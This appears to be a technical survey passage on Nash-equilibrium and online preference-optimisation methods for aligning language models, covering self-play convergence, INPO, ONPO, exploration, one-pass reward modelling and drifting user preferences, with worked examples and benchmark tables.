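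The latest policy can behave very differently from the average. In plain self-play, the policy takes mirror-descent steps against itself with no penalty. In the example, the Nash policy without a penalty gives each response a third of the time, and self-play moves away from it at every step. The three win rates always add up to 1.5 and the policy's average win rate against itself is 1/2, so the product of the three probabilities falls with each step unless all the win rates are equal. This product is largest when the probabilities are equal, so the policy spirals outwards. Near the centre with α = 1, it completes a circuit in about 28 steps and doubles its distance from the centre with each circuit. A developer who stopped the training would serve mostly A, mostly B or mostly C, depending on when they stopped.

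A penalty can stop self-play from spiralling. Munos and colleagues did not expect the latest policy in self-play to converge, but they cite a proof that it does in the penalised game, at a speed that depends on the reference policy's rarest response. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee for penalised self-play. With a constant step size α of up to 4β/(1 + 4β²), the distance to the Nash policy shrinks by a factor of 1 − αβ at every step, with no added error. At β = 0.1, the largest such step size is 0.38, and the distance halves at least every 18 steps. Penalised self-play with small steps therefore has a better guarantee than Nash-MD and does not need the mixture as an opponent.

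*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes staying close to the current policy as necessary, as far as is known, for the latest policy to converge exponentially fast in general. Without this restraint, the updates become the sequence of best responses that jumped from A to C to B. The penalty towards the reference is less essential, since *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) proves convergence without it for a method that extrapolates from the last two sets of win rates, which counteracts the rotation.

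*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) connected self-play to identity preference optimisation (IPO), a close relative of DPO. IPO uses a squared loss to train the difference between two responses' log-ratios, log(π/π_ref), towards a fixed target of 1/(2β). When the current policy generates both responses, the average IPO gradient equals the self-play gradient in the penalised game, and the loss is stationary only at the Nash policy.

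### The summarisation experiment

A language model has too many possible responses to compute the exact Nash-MD step. Munos and colleagues approximated it for a model that summarised Reddit posts. They mixed the current and reference policies one token at a time, which only approximates the mixture over whole responses. The current policy generated one summary and the mixture generated another. A preference model with 3 billion parameters, trained on about 93,000 human comparisons, estimated the probability that the first would be preferred. They then updated the policy with one gradient step that favoured successful summaries, subject to a KL penalty. They set the reference policy's weight in the mixture as a separate parameter, so the theorem does not cover this version.

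After 10,000 steps, a much larger model, PaLM 2, compared the policies. With 2,000 samples per comparison, the margin of error was about 2 points.

| Opponent during training | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against RLHF policy |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy (self-play) | 98% | 49% |
| Mixture, 12.5% reference | 98% | 60% |
| Mixture, 25% reference | 99% | 52% |
| Mixture, 37.5% reference | 99% | 56% |
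| Mixture, 50% reference | 99% | 50% |
| Mixture, 75% reference | 97% | 28% |
| Reference only | 94% | 15% |

The policy trained with 12.5% of the reference in the mixture beat every other policy in the experiment. The policy trained only against the reference beat the reference 94% of the time but lost heavily to all the other policies, so learning to beat one fixed opponent did not transfer to others. Moving averages of past weights did no better than the best mixtures.

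These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were small, and the preference model stayed fixed, so the policies received no new human judgements. Munos and colleagues also say that the comparison with RLHF does not show which approach is better, because the two used different learned models. With the penalty included, the preference model used in training favoured the best Nash-MD policy over RLHF by 77% to 23%, while PaLM 2 favoured it by 60% to 40%. At least part of the gap probably comes from the overoptimisation described earlier, since a policy trained with a preference model instead of a reward model still has an incentive to exploit the model's errors.

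### Averaging over disagreements

When preferences form a cycle because people want different things, the Nash policy picks among the answers at random. In the first section's example, where equal groups of users favour terse, thorough and playful answers, each user gets their favourite a third of the time and their least favourite a third of the time. A system with access to each user's preferences could satisfy everyone, but a method that uses only the table of win probabilities cannot, because the table does not record who holds which preferences. The same game allows it if the prompt includes information about the user, since the win probabilities can then differ from user to user.

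Munos and colleagues consider the lottery an advantage over reward maximisation. They describe three nearly equal groups whose combined preferences form a cycle. A reward maximiser always gives the highest-scoring response, so a tiny change in group sizes makes it switch completely to another, while the Nash policy changes only slightly. But this contrast depends on leaving out the KL penalty. If two groups in their example are 1.5 percentage points larger than the third, the fitted rewards differ by at most about 0.02. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the Gibbs policy gives the three responses with probabilities 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so it also changes gradually.

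The Nash policy does not always protect minorities. Liu and colleagues proved that, with no penalty and no ties, it always gives a single response if a majority prefers that response to each of the others. Otherwise, it mixes at least three responses. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the votes. The Nash policy always gives the fourth, although nearly half of the judges prefer the other response in each of these comparisons.

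### How common are cycles?

A reward may be good enough if people's preferences rarely form cycles, but there is little direct evidence from human judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated dataset of cyclic human preferences. To test a model that can represent cycles, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed them by switching criteria between comparisons, such as judging one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness. This shows how an inconsistent judge could produce a cycle, but not how often judges do.

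Liu and colleagues argue on probabilistic grounds that preference cycles are almost inevitable. They simulated populations with random proportions of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% had cyclic preferences. With a fixed number of judges who rank responses at random, the chance of a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. Their main theorem also covers judges who favour some responses over others, within limits. In that model, however, the probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers one response to another follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the population as a whole has no cycle. The cycles in the theorem arise from polling a limited number of judges, so a reward model should not reproduce them.

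The evidence for AI judges is better, which matters because they supply the labels in much of this research. Counting a judge's cycles is not enough, because random errors alone can produce some of them. A judge who tossed a coin for each of three pairs would produce a cycle 25% of the time. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes that simple counts also exaggerate near-ties, because they treat a preference of 0.49 in the wrong direction the same as a preference of zero.

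The summarisation experiment contains one such doubtful cycle. PaLM 2 preferred the RLHF policy to self-play, self-play to one of the averaged policies, and that averaged policy to the RLHF policy, each about 51% of the time, which is within the margin of error. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) compared language models' choices with those that a single ranking plus random error would produce, and found the models' preferences significantly more cyclic in every combination of model and dataset. But if cycles come from a judge's inconsistency, the Nash policy reproduces that inconsistency, which developers may not want.

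Cycles can also arise when several criteria are each counted as a vote. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models this way, using measures such as accuracy, running time and output length, and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subject areas tested. It searched every trio of six measures, though, so it had many chances to find one.

The benefit of modelling cycles has been small so far. On the summarisation data, the preference model of Munos and colleagues reached about 78% accuracy, and a reward model of the same size reached about 76%. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the log-odds of each preference into a reward difference and a cyclic remainder. Adding the remainder improved one small model's score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.23%. The preferences in the example with A, B and C would fall entirely in the remainder, but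 these results suggest that reward differences account for most of what models can predict in current datasets.

The RLHF and Nash objectives differ even when the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly. With two responses whose rewards differ by r, the Gibbs policy multiplies the better response's odds under the reference policy by exp(r/β). The Nash policy multiplies them by exp((σ(r) − 1/2)/β), where σ(r) is the better response's chance of winning. If it wins 73% of the time, the exponents are 1/β and 0.23/β. If it wins 99.9% of the time, they are 6.9/β and 0.5/β, because the reward difference can keep growing but the win rate cannot exceed 100%. For small reward differences, the Nash policy needs a β about four times smaller to move equally far from the reference. After trying several values in the summarisation experiment, Munos and colleagues chose β = 0.05 for RLHF and 0.008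 for the Nash methods.

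## Nash methods that learn from sampled comparisons

Each step of Nash-MD uses the win rate of every response against the policy's opponent. A live learner has to estimate these win rates from binary judgements, one for each pair of responses it shows. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 185 judgements are enough to estimate one response's win rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Each judgement needs a new opposing response sampled from the current policy, and the estimate is out of date after the next update.

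Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* that a learner can take almost the same step without estimating win rates. Their method, INPO, trains the policy directly on pairs of its own responses, much as DPO does.

### The INPO loss

In each round, INPO aims for the policy that maximises

P(π ≻ π_t) − β KL(π‖π_ref) − (1/α − β) KL(π‖π_t).

The first KL term anchors the policy to the reference, which limits how far it can drift over the whole of training. The second anchors it to the previous policy, π_t, which limits a single step. The derivation of the Gibbs policy from the first section gives the solution:

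π_{t+1}(y) = π_ref(y)^(αβ) · π_t(y)^(1−αβ) · exp(α P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z.

This is the Nash-MD step, except that the win rates are against the current policy instead of the mixture.

As in DPO, taking the log-ratio of two responses cancels the normalising constant Z. Define

h(π; y, y′) = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − αβ log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) − (1−αβ) log(π_t(y)/π_t(y′)).

The target policy then satisfies

h(π_{t+1}; y, y′) = α (P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)).

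The learner can compute h from log-probabilities under three models, but the right-hand side still contains win rates. INPO replaces them with a constant. It draws both responses from π_t, obtains one judgement, and minimises

E[(h(π; winner, loser) − α/2)²].

A single judgement therefore gives h(π; y, y′) a target of α/2 if y wins and −α/2 if it loses. If y beats y′ with probability p, the average target is α(p − 1/2), which depends only on these two responses. But y is compared with many responses, all drawn from π_t, and the average of p over them is P(y ≻ π_t). Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss equals the expected squared error in the equation for h, plus a constant that does not depend on π.

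The cyclic example from the previous section, which starts from probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B and C, shows how this works. With α = 1, the first round looks like this:

| Pair | Share of sampled pairs | First response wins | Average target for h | h at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 36% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| A, C | 12% | 10% | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| B, C | 6% | 90% | 0.40 | −0.32 |

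No policy can meet all three targets, because h for A and C must equal the sum of the other two values. The best compromise, weighted by how often each pair occurs, gives exactly the differences between the true win rates of 0.58, 0.30 and 0.62. B's probability falls relative to C's, even though B beats C 90% of the time, because C is mostly compared with A.

The argument works only if both responses come from the current policy. Comparisons between an older version's responses measure win rates against that older version, so INPO collects new comparisons in every round instead of reusing earlier ones. If a system's judgements arrive late, it would train against an older version of the policy that it no longer serves.

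If every step is exact, the last policy converges to the Nash policy at a rate of 1/T, the same rate as Nash-MD, but with a bound at least four times as large as Nash-MD's. The theorem does not cover how many comparisons each step needs, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

### Optimistic mirror descent

When preferences form a cycle, the win rates keep changing with the policy, and a learner that reacts only to the latest ones is always one round behind. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, add a prediction that the next win rates will equal the latest ones. Their method, ONPO, keeps an auxiliary policy π′ and takes two steps per round:

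π′_{t+1}(y) ∝ π′_t(y) · exp(α P(y ≻ π_t))

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π′_{t+1}(y) · exp(α P(y ≻ π_t)).

The first step learns from the latest win rates. The second applies them again as a prediction, and the resulting policy generates the next responses. Eliminating π′ from the two formulas gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(α (2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1}))).

The exponent contains the latest win rate plus its most recent change. If C's win rate has just fallen from 0.62 to 0.58, the update uses a predicted 0.54. In the cyclic example, plain self-play with α = 1 and no penalty doubles the policy's distance from the Nash policy each circuit. With the prediction, a policy near the centre roughly halves its distance each circuit.

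ONPO fits both steps with squared losses like INPO's and reuses the same comparisons, so the prediction costs extra training but no extra judgements.

The theorem bounds the duality gap, which is twice a policy's shortfall against its most effective opponent. For the average of the policies from the first T rounds, the bound falls as 1/T, compared with 1/√T for plain mirror descent. Making the bound ten times smaller therefore takes ten times as many rounds, instead of a hundred times as many.

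This faster 1/T rate is proved only for a game without the penalty for leaving the reference policy. With the penalty, the proof fails because changes in the policy's log-probabilities add error terms that do not cancel. Zhang and colleagues argue that the penalty is unnecessary because each step stays close to the previous policy. But many small steps in the same direction can take the policy far from the reference, to responses on which the preference model is unreliable. The guarantee also applies to the average policy, while the experiments use the last one.

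### Benchmark results

Both papers trained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with comparisons from a fixed preference model, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. The baselines were iterative DPO and SPPO, a self-play method that estimates each response's win rate from a sample of opponents. Each cell shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the win rate on Arena-Hard, both in per cent.

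| Method | Llama-3-8B, July 2024 | Llama-3-8B, February 2025 | Mistral-7B, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 28.5 / 29.6 | 28.3 / 31.9 | 32.0 / 22.2 |
| SPPO | 32.8 / 29.2 | 38.5 / 32.9 | 33.1 / 24.5 |
| INPO | 42.6 / 37.8 | 44.2 / 37.0 | 35.3 / 25.3 |
| ONPO | – | 48.6 / 36.4 | 42.8 / 29.7 |

The 2024 scores are now outdated, and the models in both papers are several generations old. The comparisons between methods are still informative, but they support the theory less than they seem to.

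INPO outperforms iterative DPO even when preferences contain no cycles, so its advantage does not come mainly from handling them. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues also ran both methods with a Bradley-Terry reward model as the judge, which cannot produce cyclic preferences. INPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, against 28.3 for iterative DPO. Removing the anchor to the reference policy lowered INPO's score by only about 1 to 2 points on either benchmark.

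The experiments also departed from the loss in the theorem. For each prompt, the policy generated eight responses, and a tournament of eleven comparisons selected the best and worst for training. Because these two responses are not independent draws from the policy, the average over opponents no longer gives the true win rate. ONPO's theorem uses a step size of at most 1/2, but a test of sensitivity to step size used values from 67 to 200.

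ONPO clearly beat INPO on Mistral. On Llama, it scored 4.4 points higher than INPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.6 lower on Arena-Hard. SPPO's AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 5.7 points between the two papers on what appears to be the same starting model, so differences in training details could explain ONPO's 4.4-point gain.

### Rare responses and unseen opponents

INPO learns only about responses that its current policy samples, so, like online DPO, it can miss a good response that the reference policy rarely gives. In June 2026, *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* proved that this can make INPO exponentially slow. On a constructed problem, if the total number of samples stays below roughly (δ/4) · exp(1/(4β)), the duality gap never falls below a fixed constant, with probability at least 1 − δ. At β = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 1.8 billion samples, or 90,000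 rounds of 20,000 samples each.

Exploration is harder in the game than with a reward because, in addition to finding good responses, a Nash learner must estimate how its policy would fare against opponents it has never played. ENPO, the paper's exploratory variant of INPO, generates some of the responses with a second policy, the explorer. The explorer favours responses on which the current policy and some other candidate policy disagree strongly, relative to their disagreement on the pairs collected so far. KL-UCB measures uncertainty in a similar way, with reward functions in place of policies.

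ENPO also adds a term that raises the probability of the learner's own recent responses. XPO's bonus does nearly the opposite by lowering the probability of responses from the reference policy. In ENPO, the explorer finds new responses, and the extra term keeps the new policy close to the last one.

ENPO's regret grows roughly as √T, without the exponential factor, but the algorithm again has to estimate win rates. In round t, it compares t(t+1) stored responses with t opponents each, or about a million judgements in round 100. Halving the average regret takes four times as many rounds, and so about 256 times as many judgements. A second variant reaches log T regret, but it has to fit an explicit preference model and solve a full game in each round.

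The experiments used DENPO, a much lighter version that replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation. It started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained for three rounds of 20,000 prompts. A fixed reward model judged the training responses. The AlpacaEval 2 scores below are based on GPT-4 Turbo's judgments, and the Arena-Hard scores on GPT-4o mini's. Each score is the mean of three training runs.

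| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6 | 36.4 |
| XPO | 40.8 | 45.3 |
| INPO, default step size | 45.8 | 50.8 |
| DENPO, default step size | 44.3 | 50.7 |
| INPO, 8 times the step size | 26.8 | 17.7 |
| DENPO, 8 times the step size | 47.9 | 55.1 |

At the default step size, DENPO was no better than INPO. With larger steps, DENPO improved, while INPO ended up worse than the starting model. This suggests that DENPO's main benefit was stability, which could come from the extra term rather than the exploration. The default was the smallest step size tested and gave INPO its best results, so INPO might have done better with even smaller steps.

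### Generalised bilinear preferences

Exploration takes fewer comparisons when a few known features determine each response's reward. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, make a similar assumption that also allows cycles. Each response has a known list of d features, φ(y), and

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′)).

The learner has to estimate Θ, a d-by-d skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. Swapping the two responses therefore changes the sign of the expression, so the two win probabilities add up to one. If one feature has the same value for every response, the model can also represent ordinary Bradley-Terry rewards.

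With two features, each response can be a point on a circle, and the expression inside σ is then a constant c times the sine of the angle from y to y′. Placing A, B and C at 0°, 120° and 240° with c = 2.54 reproduces the 90% cycle. The model also predicts that a new response, D, at 60° would lose to A 90% of the time, beat B 90% of the time and beat C half the time. A learner that knew c and the positions could predict these results without any comparisons of D.

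The algorithm in Lee and colleagues' main theorem is a form of greedy sampling. In each round, it plays one response from the Nash policy for its current estimate of Θ and one from a separate exploration policy. Leaving out constants, its regret is at most the smaller of

(d⁴/(βC)) · (log T)² and d² · √(T/C) · log T.

C measures how well the exploration policy covers the features. Each weighted combination of features whose squared weights sum to one has an average squared value over the exploration policy's responses, and C is the smallest of these averages. If one of these combinations is zero for every response, C is zero and the bound is useless. With d features, C is at most 1/d.

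The (log T)² rate comes from the same kind of squared error as in the reward case, but the proof does not use the formula for the Gibbs policy. A policy wins half of its games against itself whatever Θ is, so an error in Θ matters only as far as the strongest opponent differs from the policy. For an error of size e and a distance D between the two policies, the shortfall X is at most about e · D. The penalty counts against distant opponents, which limits D to about √(X/β). Together, these bounds give X ≤ e²/β, up to constants. The argument works for any penalty with enough curvature, including the KL divergence.

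The earlier theorems on greedy sampling needed no coverage assumption, but their bounds had a factor exponential in 1/β, which C replaces here. With ten features, C = 0.1, β = 1 and all constants set to 1, both new bounds still exceed 3 million for a million rounds, although the regret can't exceed 1 million. The learner must also know the features in advance and solve each estimated game exactly, which nobody can do over all the responses of a language model. Lee and colleagues tested the theory only in preliminary numerical simulations.

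### Nash mirror descent over sampled responses

A game with only a few responses is easy to solve, so *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, September 2026) computes a Nash policy separately for each prompt, without changing the model's weights. The model generates N responses, and a preference model estimates a table of win probabilities between them. Nash Mirror Descent then starts with equal probabilities on the N responses and repeats ONPO's two steps, using win rates calculated from the table. It averages the resulting policies and samples the answer from the average. A second method, Best-of-Nash, solves the same game exactly by linear programming.

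For N = 16, the table has 16² = 256 cells. The 16 cells on the diagonal are 1/2 by definition, and each of the others is one minus its mirror image, so 120 queries are enough. At 50 milliseconds each, running them one after another would add 6 seconds to the response time. Running them in parallel would shorten the delay but not reduce the total computation. If each response has 500 tokens, the preference model processes about 120,000 tokens to choose among 16 responses totaling 8,000 tokens. A reward model would need to score only the 16 responses. The system also cannot display the answer as the model generates it, because all 16 responses and the comparisons must be complete first.

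The mirror descent itself takes almost no time. Each round takes only about 256 multiplications, and by the paper's analysis, 121 rounds are enough to ensure that no mixture of the 16 responses beats the result more than 55% of the time according to the preference model.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the methods with N = 64, which requires 2,016 queries per prompt. The table gives percentage win rates against each dataset's reference answers, as judged by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Borda method picks the response with the highest average win rate in the table.

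| Dataset | Starting model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9 | 73.5 | 73.1 | 72.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9 | 48.8 | 46.7 | 45.7 |

All three methods improved on the starting model. With only 100 prompts per dataset, the differences between them are within the noise. They also often chose the same response. In one check, the Borda winner beat each of the other 63 responses in 73.8% of the samples, and in those samples the Nash policy always gives that response. At most about a quarter of the samples could therefore have had a cycle among their best responses.

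Because the weights stay fixed, the system does not learn from one prompt to the next, and it cannot choose a response that the model did not sample. Hosseini and colleagues note that fine-tuning is still necessary when the model rarely produces good responses.

### Who made the comparisons

The comparisons in these experiments came from fixed models rather than live people. INPO, ONPO and Inference-Time Nash Alignment used preference models, and INPO was also tested with a reward model. DENPO used a reward model throughout. Other language models judged the final results.

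A fixed judge can compare responses immediately and as often as training requires, so eleven comparisons per prompt, or even 2,016, are practical. At 30 seconds per comparison, a person would need an hour for the 120 comparisons among 16 responses. A chat user who saw two responses would make at most one comparison. INPO's loss needs only one comparison per prompt, provided that both responses are drawn at random from the current policy. The published experiments did not test this version.

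## One-pass reward modelling and drifting preferences

KL-UCB, greedy sampling and XPO all refit their model to the whole feedback history in every round, so the computation in round t grows at least linearly with t. If each round makes one pass through the history, 10,000 rounds take 1 + 2 + … + 10,000, or about 50 million, gradient calculations. A method that used only the newest comparison would need 10,000. At a millisecond per calculation, refitting would take about 14 hours and the other method 10 seconds.

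Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) note in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* that fitting a reward model accurately takes about log t passes per round rather than one, which raises the total to roughly 440 million calculations. Their alternative uses each comparison once, discards it, and keeps a fixed-size summary of past comparisons.

### The one-pass update

The method assumes the Bradley-Terry model with a reward that is linear in known features,

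r(x,y) = φ(x,y)ᵀθ.

The d features φ can come from a language model with its last layer removed, in which case θ holds the weights of a new last layer. Only θ changes during learning. For a comparison of y with y′, let z = φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′), let p = σ(zᵀθ) be the predicted probability that y wins, and let c be 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses. The logistic loss then has gradient (p − c)z and Hessian p(1 − p)zzᵀ.

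The learner stores θ and a d-by-d matrix M, which starts as λ times the identity matrix. Each comparison leads to four steps:

1. Calculate p and a temporary matrix M̃ = M + α p(1 − p)zzᵀ.
2. Move the weights to θ − α M̃⁻¹(p − c)z.
3. If the weights are now longer than a fixed limit B, replace them with the nearest permitted ones, measuring distance with M̃.
4. Recalculate p with the new weights and add p(1 − p)zzᵀ to M.

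This works because the total loss on past comparisons is roughly quadratic near its minimum. The location of the minimum and the curvature there are then enough to describe the loss, and θ and M approximate these two quantities. The update is a form of mirror descent in which M defines distance, so the weights move less in directions covered by many comparisons than in directions with little data.

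With a single feature, suppose θ = 0, M = 1, α = 1 and z = 1. Then p is 0.5 and M̃ is 1.25, and θ rises to 0.4 if y wins. After about 100 comparisons M is around 25, so the same prediction error would move θ by only 0.02.

Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in the estimated reward difference for any pair is at most w · √(zᵀM⁻¹z) in every round. Here w is of order √d, up to logarithmic factors, and the square root measures the uncertainty about that pair. In the one-feature example, the square root is 0.2 when M is 25 and 0.1 when M is 100. Earlier analyses of refitting gave bounds larger by a factor of at least √κ, where κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). κ is about 5 if rewards differ by at most 1, and about 22,000 if they differ by up to 10, which makes √κ about 148.

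### What constant cost leaves out

The time and memory needed for each update do not grow with t, but they do grow with d. The experiments used 4,096 features, so M has 16.8 million entries, and updating it takes thousands of times more arithmetic than calculating one gradient. Compared with a refitting method that saves the features of past comparisons, the one-pass method needs about a tenth of the arithmetic over 10,000 rounds. It saves memory only after 4,096 comparisons, because M takes up as much space as that many feature differences. In practice, Li and colleagues avoid building M and approximate the step with an iterative method that needs only products of second derivatives with a vector. The theorems do not cover this approximation.

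The theorem's settings would also make a model of this size learn far too slowly. If the features and the true weights have length at most 1, the prescribed λ for 4,096 features is about 1.1 million. One comparison adds at most 1 to M in any direction, so the weights would hardly have moved after 10,000 comparisons.

If developers discard comparisons, they cannot later remove an unreliable judge's comparisons and refit the reward model. They also cannot recalculate old features after retraining the network that produces them, and Li and colleagues leave changing features to future work. However, late judgements cause less trouble than they do for INPO, because a reward model can be fitted to responses that the current policy did not write.

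### Passive, active and deployed learning

In passive collection, the learner does not choose which prompts and responses people compare. Since it cannot test uncertain responses, it chooses a policy pessimistically. It computes the lowest average reward each policy could have, given the error bound, and picks the policy with the highest such value. The chosen policy's average reward falls short of the best policy's by at most about √d · √(ΦᵀM⁻¹Φ), where Φ is the best policy's average feature vector. If the comparisons never tested those features, more data of the same kind will not reduce the bound.

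In active collection, the learner chooses the prompt and both responses, selecting the pair with the largest uncertainty. After T comparisons, it adopts the policy that maximises the average of all its reward estimates. That policy's shortfall is at most about d√(κ/T), whatever the starting data covered. This method suits paid annotators, because the learner may request a comparison of two bad responses if the label is informative.

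In deployment, a user supplies the prompt and has to read what the system shows. Li and colleagues therefore restrict which responses the learner can show. A response stays in the "promising set" if, for every alternative, its estimated reward plus the uncertainty about the difference is at least as high as the alternative's estimated reward. The learner shows the pair from this set with the largest uncertainty.

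Suppose responses A, B and C have estimated rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The gap between A and C is 1, which is more than its uncertainty of 0.6, so the learner rules out A. The gap between B and C is 0.5, which is less than its uncertainty of 0.7, so B could still be as good as C, and the learner shows B and C. Once the uncertainty about B and C falls below 0.5, the learner rules out B too and shows C twice.

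The average regret, which counts both responses, is at most about

d√(κT).

This setting has no KL penalty, so the log T rates from earlier do not apply. With 4,096 features, rewards that differ by at most 1 and all constants set to 1, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 85 million rounds. Computing the promising set also requires comparing every possible response, so an implementation for a language model has to compare a sample of responses instead.

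### The experiments

An early version of the paper tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with UltraFeedback comparisons. In the passive test, which used 30,000 comparisons, the one-pass method was more accurate than ordinary gradient training, with most of the advantage in the first 10,000. In the active test, each method could use 6,400 comparisons. The table shows the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs and the training time, averaged over five runs.

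| Choice of comparisons | Update | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Refitting | 69.5% | 4,876 s |
| Most uncertain | Refitting | 69.8% | 4,982 s |
| Random | One-pass | 69.0% | 1,456 s |
| Most uncertain | One-pass | 70.4% | 1,489 s |

The one-pass method was about 3.3 times faster than the baseline. With batches of eight, refitting on everything collected so far would need about 400 times as many gradient calculations, so either other work, such as running the 8-billion-parameter model, took most of the time or the baseline did much less than a full refit. The differences in accuracy are small. With random comparisons, the one-pass update was half a point worse than refitting, so its lead in the last row depends on how the comparisons are chosen.

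To test deployment, Li and colleagues split UltraFeedback into 20 parts and processed them in order. Their rule for choosing which two responses to show earned more reward and won more often than showing two random responses, the two with the highest scores, or the best and the worst. Later versions of the paper add Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a second dataset, Mixture2, and report that the method worked there too. None of these data came from live users, and the deployment test did not include a change in preferences.

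### Why old comparisons cause a lag

The theorems assume that θ never changes. Suppose users of a coding assistant prefer a brief answer to a detailed one in 70% of 10,000 comparisons. Then a new interface makes long answers easier to read, and the rate falls to 30%. An estimator that weights all comparisons equally gives a rate of 66% after 1,000 new comparisons and 57% after 5,000. The estimate falls to 50% only after 10,000, and until then the system favours brief answers even though most users now prefer detailed ones.

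The one-pass method has the same weakness. M only grows, so the steps keep shrinking, and an old conclusion takes longer to undo the more evidence there is behind it. The deployment rule makes this worse because a learner that has settled on C shows it twice and gets no information from that prompt. Only comparisons on other prompts could then reveal that users have come to prefer B. A learner with a KL penalty still samples alternatives.

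One remedy is a sliding window, which uses only the last m comparisons. Another is discounting, which in each round multiplies the weight of every past comparison by a number γ slightly below 1. Both reduce the lag but add noise.

| Data used | New comparisons until the estimate reaches 50% | Standard error at a steady 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 0.5 points |
| Last 1,000 | 500 | 1.4 points |
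| Last 100 | 50 | 4.6 points |
| Discounted, γ = 0.998 | 346 | 1.4 points |
| Discounted, γ = 0.98 | 34 | 4.6 points |

For the same noise, discounting adapts to a change in preferences sooner than a window but takes longer to discard old data completely. After 1,000 new comparisons, γ = 0.998 still gives the earlier ones 14% of the weight, while a window of 1,000 contains none of them. With either method, the noise eventually stops falling even as more comparisons arrive. If preferences are stable, the learner keeps making errors that it could have removed by keeping all the data.

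Son and colleagues applied discounting to DPO in 2024. Their method, non-stationary DPO, weights each comparison's loss exponentially less as the comparison ages. In the coding example, the difference in implicit reward between the brief and the detailed answer should fall from 0.85 to −0.85. After 1,000 new comparisons, a perfect fit still gives 0.68 with ordinary DPO, but −0.60 with non-stationary DPO at γ = 0.998.

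Discounting also fits the one-pass method, because the learner can multiply M by γ in each round without storing any comparisons. A sliding window would have to store its comparisons to remove them later. With discounting, M levels off and the steps stop shrinking. Uncertainty grows again about pairs that nobody has compared recently, so B would eventually return to the promising set. Li and colleagues' guarantees do not extend to this discounted variant.

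### Learning from rankings when utilities change

In *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse a learner that proposes several options in each round and sees only how a person ranks them. Each option has a utility between −1 and 1, which can change from round to round. The rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists. An option is ranked first with probability proportional to exp(utility/τ), and each later place is filled from the remaining options in the same way. The temperature τ sets how random the rankings are.

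For a window of m rounds, the error in the estimated utilities is at most

a/√m + (the sum of all changes in utility within the window).

At 95% confidence, a is about 33 when τ = 1 and all four options are ranked in every round. If utilities change by 0.0001 per round, the bound is smallest for a window of about 3,000 rounds, where it is 0.9, nearly half of the whole range. The bound is pessimistic, but the simulations also needed long windows, of at least 50,000 rounds in runs of 10 million.

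The factor a grows without limit as τ approaches zero, because near-certain choices reveal little about the size of a difference in utility. Some randomness in people's choices therefore helps the learner. Too much randomness makes the utilities hard to infer, so a also grows without limit as τ increases.

Rankings don't show how much better one option is than another, which leads to the paper's main negative result. Suppose people compare two options, A and B, and always rank the better one first. In one case, A is better by 0.2 in 60% of rounds and B is better by 1 in the other 40%, so B is better on average by 0.28. In the other case, A is better by 1 in the 60% and B by 0.2 in the 40%, so A is better on average by 0.52. If the rounds come in the same order, both cases produce identical rankings, so any learner must have an average regret of at least 0.18 per round in one of them. Liu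 and colleagues construct similar pairs for any τ up to 0.1 and prove that regret must grow in proportion to T, even if people rank every option in every round.

For constant τ, the regret is sublinear in the number of rounds T if the total change in utility, P, grows more slowly than T. When people rank only the options shown, learning from rankings instead of numerical utilities adds at most about P^(1/5) · T^(4/5) to the regret, up to logarithmic factors. With P = 10 and a million rounds, this is about 0.1 per round if we set the constant to 1 and ignore the logarithmic factors.

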